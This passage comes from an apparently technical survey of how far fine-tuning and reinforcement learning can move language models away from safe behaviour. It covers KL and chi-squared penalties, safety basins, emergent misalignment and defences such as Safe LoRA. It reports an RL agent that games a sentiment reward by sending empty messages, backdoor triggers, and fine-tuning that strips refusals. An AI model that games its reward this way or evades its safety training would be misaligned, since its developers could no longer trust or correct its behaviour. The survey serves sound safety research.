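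*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) studies rewards that a program can check, such as a point for a correct answer, and bounds the change in safety by the covariance between safety and reward. If correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be harmful, the optimal policy is exactly as safe as the base.

Even a bad correlation between reward and harm may do little damage. Suppose the base model answers half of its attempts at a problem correctly, and every harmful response counts as correct. However small β is, the optimum at most doubles the rate of harm, from one to two in a million, because the ordinary correct responses, which already make up half of the total, gain probability too. The divergence can reach 0.69 nats, at which the general bound permits a harm rate of nearly 7 per cent. If the base model answers only one attempt in a thousand correctly, the rate of harm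 can rise a thousandfold, so hard problems carry more risk than easy ones.

This argument resembles the one for the correction d = −0.5x, which is safe well beyond the small-gain limit because of its direction. But the argument describes the exact optimum of the objective. Real networks stop short of it and use the same weights for many tasks, so training can change behaviour on prompts where no reward applied.

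### When each action changes later states

Researchers proved related bounds for robots and game-playing agents before language models became common. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, consider an agent that receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, for instance 1 for every step in which it touches a person. A discount γ below one gives later costs less weight, so a cost t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much. The expected total must stay below a limit d. Each update maximises an estimate of the reward under two conditions: an estimate of the total cost stays below d, and the new policy's average KL divergence from the previous one stays below δ. The true cost then satisfies

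total cost ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy takes over again.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400ε. If no single step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. For ε = 1, the theorem's bound on the violation is therefore 14 times the highest total cost that any policy could incur. The bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 1 when ε = 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

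The bound is so weak because of the closed loop. A different action leads to different states, where later actions may also have higher costs, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon. A discount of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, which contributes a factor of 10,000. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that steps small enough for a strict guarantee would be too small in practice. Their algorithm takes larger steps, and in simulations it trained walking robots while enforcing the constraints. These experiments are much better evidence for the method than the bound is.

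Another weakness is that δ limits the distance from the previous policy, which moves with every update. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) gives an example in which the average action shifts by the same amount each time. The divergence per update stays constant, but the divergence from the original policy grows with the square of the number of updates, so a hundred updates of 0.01 nats each lead to a divergence of 100 nats. Measuring divergence from a fixed base model avoids this drift.

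Later work has only partly removed the dependence on the horizon. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the variability of costs as well as their average, but its bound still contains 1/(1 − γ)². *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that classical bounds are vacuous for long outputs because they grow with the square of the response length. It derives tighter bounds and enforces its limit on whole sequences, which gives the first non-vacuous guarantee that each update improves the reward, but this guarantee does not limit harm. When a chatbot's response is judged harmful or harmless as a whole, the rare-event bound above is simpler and depends on the horizon only through the sum of the token divergences.

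### When the base only imitates the trusted policy

So far the trusted policy has been the base model itself. Often, however, the trusted policy is human behavior, and the base model is a network trained to predict what people write. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting the KL divergence from this network can then fail to keep the new policy safe, even where the same limit on divergence from human behavior would succeed.

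Suppose the people being imitated never take some action X. The imitator can't be certain of this, so it gives X a probability of one in a million. KL(people‖imitator), which training minimises, is still negligible. A new policy that always takes X has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people. A budget of 14 nats measured from the imitator therefore lets the policy take X every time, although the same budget measured from the people would not allow X at all.

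Their main theorem is that this gap is hard to close even for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis there is a second one under which people behave the same way until some event E occurs and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. If E has never happened, no data can distinguish the two. The second hypothesis has half the weight for each extra bit in its program. If the addition takes 20 bits, it has about a millionth of the original's weight, and an agent can adopt the behaviour it predicts with a KL divergence of only about 14 nats from the imitator.

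The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it then continues. More training data does not lower the rival's weight unless the data contains E. As the data grows, more of the simple events will have already occurred, so the agent needs a slightly more complex one. But the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

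Real networks are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text. An agent built on it played a teacher in a chat, and Mixtral itself played the student. Another program rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Each chat lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's total KL divergence from the base model over the chat was limited to either 10 or 20 nats.

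With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, and the sentiment program gave each of those replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success. In longer chats with the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower, so a low KL divergence per token does not indicate that a policy is safe.

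In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If so, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from real conversations, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the base model's imitation of them.

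The experiment was small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. It clearly showed the one-time KL penalty, but it did not test whether policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple, which the theory also needs.

As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the people. If one of these models is correct, limiting the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as applying the same limit to its divergence from the people. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator yet.

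An imperfect model can let the correction get around the limit, as it can with corrections that respond to prediction errors. This gap disappears if the trusted policy is a tested language model rather than the people it imitates, but the limits on rare outputs remain.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in the probability of any event, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimal agent under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward, even when the base is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any output to which the base gives zero probability.

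### Rewards with rare, extreme errors

A policy can produce outputs that are rare under the base model while adding little to the KL divergence, which also matters when the reward is wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence, while its true value is no better than the base model's.

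For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the base model, and a new model raises that chance to 1/t, which adds at least 1 to the average reward. The table gives the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence for three choices of t. The chi-squared divergence is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new model's responses.

| Reward threshold t | Chance under the base | Chance under the new model | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
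|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

The more extreme the error, the less KL divergence the model needs to exploit it. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

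Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, found them mostly consistent with light tails, and searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward input they found in 1 per cent of responses would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So this failure seems unlikely with those reward models, although the independence assumption is probably false in practice. A bounded reward prevents the extreme case.

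Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a chi-squared penalty instead. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of a million counts as 13.8, whereas the chi-squared divergence counts it as nearly a million. Applied to a rare harmful output, a chi-squared limit C gives

q ≤ p + √(C × p(1 − p))

With p at one in a million and C = 1.72, the chi-squared limit permits a rate of 0.13 per cent. Any model within this limit is also within 1 nat of the base in KL divergence, but a KL limit of 1 nat alone would permit 9.5 per cent. A safer base also lowers the rate the chi-squared limit permits, by about 32-fold if p is a thousand times smaller. The chi-squared limit is still much weaker than a cap on every ratio.

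Their main theorem concerns a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is R under the base policy. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − R²)C)) / R

where C is the chi-squared divergence. With R = 0.8 and C = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, while a proxy gain below 0.6 guarantees nothing. The theorem requires the true correlation, which a designer can only estimate.

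When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and scored it with a larger one, training without a penalty lowered the score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty instead raised the score to 16.81, and a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty, so it is only weak evidence that chi-squared is better.

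The effect of a closed loop was much clearer in a simulation of insulin dosing, where a policy can stay close to the base policy in each dose and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because small differences in dose accumulate. Penalties on the difference between actions did not improve on the base policy's true reward of about −73,000. With a chi-squared penalty on the difference between the states and actions the two policies reach, the learned policy's true reward was about −48,000, close to the −43,000 of a policy trained on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a single chatbot response, since the response contains all the tokens that the model has chosen. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because later inputs also come from the tools or users.

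### Constraining the tokens that matter

A divergence limit treats every token alike, but a few tokens can decide whether a response is safe. Qi and colleagues found that aligned models differ from their unaligned versions mostly in the first few tokens of an answer to a harmful request. When they made the unaligned Llama-2-7B begin with an apology and a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 per cent. Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the aligned model's rate from 1.5 to 88 per cent and changed its predictions most at the first tokens.

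They therefore designed a training objective with a separate constraint strength at each position: 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 afterwards. As a token becomes more likely than it was under the aligned model, training pushes its probability up less. For instance, once the probability has grown tenfold, the push is 2 per cent of normal at the second to fifth positions, but 89 per cent at later ones.

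The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers after training. Before training, the rate was between 0 and 1.7 per cent.

| Training data | Harmful, ordinary training | Harmful, constrained training | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Hidden trigger, with trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
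| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This is a large benefit for a small loss in most tasks. It also shows that where a model diverges can matter more than how much. But the method gives no bound on harm, and it works only if whoever controls the training uses it. It doesn't protect against someone who writes the first tokens of the answer for the model, since the constraint mainly preserves the model's own opening. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by their relevance to safety instead of their position. It compares an aligned model with its unaligned version on harmful questions and uses the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most.

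### How far fine-tuning moves a model in practice

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained several models of up to 32 billion weights for safety, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings and no KL penalty. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models diverged further from their starting points, though larger models lost less. In a further test with 48 settings, most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the starting model, and helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3.

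For a 500-token response, this range corresponds to 10 to 150 nats. At 10 nats, the rare-event bound allows the probability of a one-in-a-million output to rise to 76 per cent, and from 13.8 nats onwards it sets no limit. The measured safety scores declined gradually, so the bound is extremely conservative for ordinary fine-tuning. But an average safety score over a few hundred prompts can't show whether a one-in-a-million output has become a thousand times as likely.

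Other measurements also show large divergences. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a median of 0.40 bits per byte between 66 fine-tuned models and their bases. This is about 1.1 nats per token at four bytes per token, although the models and texts differ from those in the other experiments. *DataShield* (2026) found that models trained on harmless examples its method had rated as low-risk stayed close to the aligned original on harmful prompts. Divergence on such prompts is therefore a useful warning sign, even where it is too large to prove anything.

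Tighter limits can also block useful learning. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that training without a KL penalty improved mathematical reasoning more than training with one. The penalty becomes extremely large for tokens to which the base assigns almost no probability, and new ways of reasoning may need those tokens. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) examined models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow harmful task. A KL penalty suppressed this effect, but it also made harmless tasks hard to learn if they differed from the model's usual behavior. A little further training without the penalty brings the problem back.

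A KL penalty also preserves the base model's faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the best policy under this penalty keeps some probability for every bad output the base can produce. Lowering that probability further worsens the score on the penalised objective.

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose to change the base policy, so that it tolerates more divergence. During safety training, they maximise the lowest average reward that any model within a given KL divergence could have. For a small divergence D, this worst case is approximately

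average reward − √(2D × variance of the reward)

so the method favours a base model whose responses are consistently good over one that has a slightly higher average but occasional bad responses. This is similar to designing a control loop with a small gain before adding a correction.

Models trained this way refused more harmful requests after later fine-tuning than models with ordinary safety training, and they learned the new task about equally well. The method also helped preserve mathematical skill during further training on programming: a model with ordinary mathematics training fell from 73 to 42 per cent on a standard test, while the best model trained with this method fell to 64.5 per cent.

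However, the mathematics does not guarantee these results, because the formula uses the divergence of a whole response and the researchers chose its size from per-token measurements. For a 500-token response, a range of 0.02 to 0.3 nats is only 1/500 of the divergence they observed.

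## Language models whose weights are changed by fine-tuning

A KL penalty limits how far a model's outputs can move, but developers often fine-tune without one. The correction is then a change in the weights. A model with 7 billion weights is a point in 7-billion-dimensional space, and fine-tuning moves it to another point. The distance between them is an obvious measure of the correction's authority. If every model within some radius of the aligned one were safe, developers could train freely within that radius, just as a robot can learn freely under a safe cap on its correction.

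An early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), found that fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples undermined the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets also weakened refusals, though less.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such a radius by experiment in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They picked a random direction in weight space and scaled it so that a step of 1 would change each layer by as much as the layer's size. They then moved the weights along this direction in small steps and counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse.

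They tested four aligned open models, versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each kept refusing harmful requests until its weights had moved a certain distance, and then its refusals disappeared almost at once. They call the safe region a safety basin. The models still wrote fluent text after they stopped refusing, so the perturbation had not simply broken them. Their general abilities declined more gradually with distance.

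Fine-tuning easily moved the models out of the basin. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples raised the share of 520 harmful requests it failed to refuse from 0.2 to 85.2 per cent, and a hundred examples raised it to 95.4 per cent. Mixing a hundred safe examples with the hundred harmful ones kept the rate at about 0.2 per cent.

Peng, Chen and colleagues conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside the basin. This is almost true by definition, and it helps developers only if they know where the edge lies in the direction that training will move the weights. The basin experiments don't show this. *AsFT* (2025), which formally defines the basin, also uses random directions to do so.

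One proposed warning score for fine-tuning risk is the average safety margin along random directions. Llama 2 had a higher score than Vicuna and stayed slightly safer after the same harmful training, but two models are too few to show that the score predicts anything.

### Why random changes are a poor test

Suppose a model's safety depends on 100 independent directions out of 7 billion. A random step of length 1 spreads over all dimensions and moves the model only about 0.00012 along the sensitive ones. An update entirely within the sensitive directions could do the same damage with about 1/8,400 of the length. Training favours directions that change behaviour, so a model can stay safe under large random changes to its weights and still become unsafe after a very small trained change.

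Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random, worst-case and trained directions of weight change in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. For Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave the safety score unchanged when the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. When they instead moved the weights in the most damaging direction an optimiser found, the model lost all its measured abilities at the smallest step they tried.

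The effects of fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Moving the weights from Qwen2.5-7B toward its developer's long-context version had much the same effect as moving them in a random direction. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, gave a narrower safe region. Ten steps of training on harmful examples quickly destroyed the model's refusals but left its mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

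They also prove a bound that holds for every direction, including the worst. It applies to a model whose operator adds fresh random noise to the weights before use. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the noisy model's average safety score is p, then after any weight change of length r the average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The bound then guarantees a score of at least 0.5 for every change up to a length of 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 250, so the model tolerates random changes about 65,000 times as long as the trained changes that the theorem covers.

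A certified radius of 0.0038 is too small for any useful training. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate in its first step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 7 billion weights, that step is about 0.8 long, or about 200 times the radius.

The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the model. If a model is safe exactly when one particular combination of its weights stays below a threshold, a change along that combination lowers the score as fast as the formula allows.

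Chen, Wei and colleagues conjecture that random noise does at least as much damage as fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data. In support, they trained a small, 127-million-weight model with noise added to its weights, and it forgot less during later fine-tuning. Their Alpaca result shows that the conjecture doesn't extend to all harmless data.

### Bounds from the size of the weight changes

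Another approach is to follow a weight change through the network and bound its effect on the output. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start with one layer, which multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and applies a simple function to the result. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW and earlier layers change h by Δh, the product changes by

WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh

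The first term passes on the change from earlier layers, the second adds this layer's own change, and the third is the interaction between the two changes. Peng, Zhang and colleagues drop the third term because they treat it as small, but it matters in a deep network.

Suppose that each layer's matrix changes by at most a fraction δ of its norm, or gain, and that the simple function never amplifies differences. Measure the output change against the worst-case output scale, which is the size of the input multiplied by the norms of all the layers. If the bound after one layer is r, the bound after the next is (1 + δ)r + δ. After n layers it is

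(1 + δ)ⁿ − 1

For a plain network with 64 layers, this gives the following limits.

| Relative change in every layer | Permitted output change, relative to the worst-case scale |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.6% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 5% | 21.7 times |
| 10% | 445 times |

A 1 per cent change in every layer permits the output to change by almost as much as its largest possible size. Keeping the output change below 1 per cent of that maximum would require changing each layer by less than 0.016 per cent.

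Even these figures make the limit look tighter than it is, because real outputs are usually far smaller than the worst-case scale. If each layer amplifies a typical signal by only half its norm, the output after 64 layers is 2⁶⁴ times smaller than that scale. The 89 per cent limit then permits a change about 10¹⁹ times as large as the output.

Attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw information from others, adds a further obstacle. A plain layer multiplies the signal by fixed weights, so its gain is finite. An attention layer calculates how much each token matters by multiplying signals with each other. Take a token with signal q that attends to two others with signals s and −s. Attention gives them shares proportional to e^(qs) and e^(−qs), so the output is

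s × tanh(qs)

Near q = 0, a small change in q changes the output by s² times that amount. This gain is 100 for s = 10 and 10,000 for s = 100, so no single number bounds it for all inputs. Language models normalise signals before attention, which limits s, but the bound is still large.

Small weight changes can also have a large effect on attention, because attention weights depend exponentially on attention scores. Each score depends on two weight matrices, and a 1 per cent change in both can shift a score by about 2 per cent of its maximum size. If that maximum is 50, the shift is 1, which can multiply one token's attention weight relative to another's by 2.7.

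### How training can turn towards safety-relevant directions

Harmless training often moves a model's weights along sensitive directions, even though it should almost always miss them if they are so rare. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that training may start out perpendicular to these directions and then curve towards them.

They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses to a set of safety prompts. If the base model is already perfect by this measure, the loss of safety equals the KL divergence of the base model from the tuned one on those prompts. For a small weight change Δθ it is approximately

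½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly small weight changes alter the output probabilities. The sensitive directions are those in which F is largest.

Their alignment instability condition has three parts:

1. Most of the sensitivity lies in a small number of directions.
2. The first fine-tuning step is almost perpendicular to those directions.
3. As the weights move, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later steps towards them.

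To see how the third part works, let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its derivatives, which describes the curvature. Training for a short time t moves the weights by

−t g + (t²/2) H g + …

The first term has almost no sensitive component, but the second can have a large one.

In an example with two weights, let a be a weight that matters only for the new task and s one that matters for safety. Training starts with both at zero and minimises the loss −a − 0.1as. At first only a affects the loss, so the first step does not change s. Once a has grown, raising s also lowers the loss, and training increases s at a rate of 0.1a. Since a grows in proportion to time, s grows with the square of time. If the damage to safety is 50s², the damage grows with the fourth power of time.

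| Training time t | Safety weight s | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Each doubling of training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a developer who checked the model at t = 0.5 would see almost nothing wrong. The drifting gain in the aircraft example posed a similar danger because it approached instability while the tracking error kept shrinking.

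Springer and colleagues derive this quartic law for any model that meets their condition. They state that the loss of safety is at least of order λγ²t⁴, where λ is the sensitivity and γ is the strength of the curvature effect. The extra λ looks like a mistake, because their definition of γ already includes the sensitivity and their detailed proof ends with γ²t⁴.

#### What the proof leaves open

A more serious gap is that the proof subtracts an unknown remainder of order t³ from the t⁴ term. Early in training t³ is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. The two-weight example avoids this problem only because its damage is exactly quadratic in s. A small initial overlap with the sensitive directions can also cancel the drift at first. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the proof subtracts another term of order t², so the result holds only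 when the curvature effect is stronger than the rotation.

The theorem also describes idealised training, in which the weights follow the exact gradient continuously, whereas real training takes finite steps on random batches, usually with Adam. The assumption that the base model is perfect is less of a problem, because an appendix replaces it with a weaker local condition.

For real models, Springer and colleagues' theorem supports neither their claim that the loss of safety is "structurally inevitable" nor their claim that existing defences can't prevent it. Inevitability depends on the third part of the condition, which they did not measure because the calculation takes too much computation. The theorem also covers only training without a defence. In the two-weight example, removing the s component from every step keeps s at zero, so the damage never starts. A fixed projection of this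 kind can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate, but the quartic law doesn't show how much damage that would cause.

#### What the experiments tested

To test the first part of the condition, they estimated F from 100 safe responses, after compressing each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers. A few large eigenvalues dominated, as the condition requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration was inevitable.

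They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, mostly with 100 examples each. An AI judge scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small matrix product that is added to them. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full |
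|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| School mathematics | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| Selected Alpaca examples | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

For each tuned model, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, which measures how much of the weight change lies in sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, the score separated the harmless datasets from most of the damaging ones. It missed the selected Alpaca examples, which look harmless but were chosen by an earlier method for their ability to break safety. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm.

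These results are moderate evidence that sensitive directions matter in full fine-tuning. They don't test the curvature effect or the quartic law, which would require tracking damage over time. In the Llama column for LoRA, fine-tuning on two harmless datasets left the score unchanged, which shows that fine-tuning doesn't always reduce safety.

### Small adapters with broad effects

The financial and medical datasets each contain bad advice in a single field, but the models are tested on requests for help with many other kinds of harm. Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on a hundred examples of risky financial advice still raised its score from 1.11 to 4.71. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

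The rank of a LoRA adapter is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer. Springer and colleagues used a rank of 64. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers, while the full matrix has nearly 16.8 million.

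A rank-1 adapter can only detect one pattern in a layer's input and add one fixed direction to its output. But its rank doesn't limit how strongly it adds that direction, and the change can affect every later layer and token. A low-rank correction is therefore limited in variety but can still have a large effect on the model's behavior.

### Defences that restrict the update

#### Projection onto a safety subspace

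Some developers release a model's weights from both before and after alignment. *Safe LoRA* (2024) uses the difference to define a safety subspace for each layer. After fine-tuning, it projects each layer's update onto that subspace and keeps only the projection if it differs too much from the original update. The method needs no extra data or training. *CSULoRA* (2026) is a variant that shrinks the components outside the subspace instead of discarding them.

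The projection guarantees that the remaining update lies in the chosen subspace, but whether such an update is safe has to be tested. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* on five models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They trained aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update inside the main alignment directions. This made the mathematics training more useful and the harmful training more harmful than using random directions that kept the same share of the update. Any change in the alignment directions seems to have a strong effect.

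The team also tried the reverse, training on a mixture with 20 per cent harmful data and removing the part of the update inside the alignment directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced mathematical ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly, with less loss of ability. When the team compared updates from useful, harmful and safety training, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

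This is strong evidence against the idea that safety occupies its own linear subspace. It doesn't rule out a more complicated separation, and a projection may still be a reasonable compromise in some cases.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA produced updates almost perpendicular to the model's main weight directions, with similarities typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This seems to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues' finding, but they compare safety updates with other updates, not with the model's existing weights. A safety update can be perpendicular to the existing weights and still overlap with later updates.

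#### Limits on weights and activations

Peng, Zhang and colleagues published a defence in April 2026 that combines two restrictions. For one of them, they record the inputs to a matrix in each layer while the aligned model refuses harmful prompts. Fine-tuning may then change the matrix's effect only along directions in which these inputs barely vary. If X contains the recorded inputs and ΔW is the permitted update, then ΔWX ≈ 0, so the matrix's output on those inputs stays almost the same.

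This is a proved property of one matrix, and it holds only while the inputs from earlier layers stay the same. The second restriction is meant to keep those inputs from shifting. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, identifies the features linked to refusals. Training then penalises, but doesn't forbid, changes in these features on harmful prompts.

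The argument for the combination is that the activations entering a layer can shift even if the layer's weights stay fixed. That is true, but for a given prompt they can shift only if fine-tuning changed some earlier layer. Protecting a few matrices is therefore not enough. A limit on every weight could still work, although the norm bounds suggest that it would have to be extremely tight.

In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the combined method had the lowest harmfulness scores of the defences tested and lost little accuracy on the new tasks. Its harmfulness scores were still the lowest when much of the training data was harmful.

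#### A change of coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, propose rewriting the model's weights in coordinates that make the part that matters for safety small, then freezing that part.

Suppose a layer has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and both of its inputs always equal 1 on safety prompts, so its output on those prompts is w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ doesn't protect this output, since training can still change w₂. If the developer instead describes the layer by the sum w₁ + w₂ and the difference w₁ − w₂, freezing the sum fixes the output on safety prompts. Training can still change the difference, which affects the output only on other inputs.

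For a real layer, the method finds suitable coordinates from the model's activations when it refuses harmful requests. Changing coordinates does not change the model's behaviour. The method then freezes the coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive and trains the rest. The table shows the harm score for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on a new task, averaged over four kinds of attack.

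| Part of the weights frozen | Harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.84 |
| 10%, original coordinates | 33.95 |
| 30%, original coordinates | 21.44 |
| 50%, original coordinates | 18.43 |
| 10%, new coordinates | 14.67 |

Freezing a tenth of the coefficients in the new coordinates worked better than freezing half of the original weights. The measured improvement is large, but a score of 14.67 is far from safe, and no theorem bounds the remaining harm. As with the previous defence, changes in earlier layers can alter the inputs the protection depends on. Kim, Won and colleagues report a better balance between safety and task performance than with methods in the original coordinates. Some trade-off between the two seems likely, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping parts of a model.

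### Reading safety scores together with capability

All of these defences rely on safety scores, which can be misleading. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argued that a safety score means little without a measure of what the model can still do. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets and asked each one 1,840 unsafe questions.

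Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no tasks often answered these questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, an AI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many such replies unsafe. A reply of "C" to a request for dangerous instructions doesn't provide any, so these models scored badly because they had become less able to write sensible answers.

The results depended on the choice of test too. After training on school mathematics, Llama-8B looked much safer than the original model on one set of questions and less safe on another. Measuring refusals also gave different results from measuring harmfulness, because a model can comply with a request and still give a safe answer. For most models, harmfulness rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, so the conclusion can depend on when training stops.

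The team used the same measurements to assess *Safe LoRA*. For each method, the table shows the version with the highest task accuracy.

| Model and task | LoRA, accuracy | LoRA, harmful | Safe LoRA, accuracy | Safe LoRA, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-8B, science | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen-8B, mathematics | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
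| Qwen-8B, science | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-4B, multiple choice | 86.9% | 48.7% | 85.9% | 5.8% |

*Safe LoRA* helped on mathematics but did worse on both measures for science. Its most impressive result, on multiple choice, may be largely due to more coherent answers. These mixed results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a subspace reliably contains safety.

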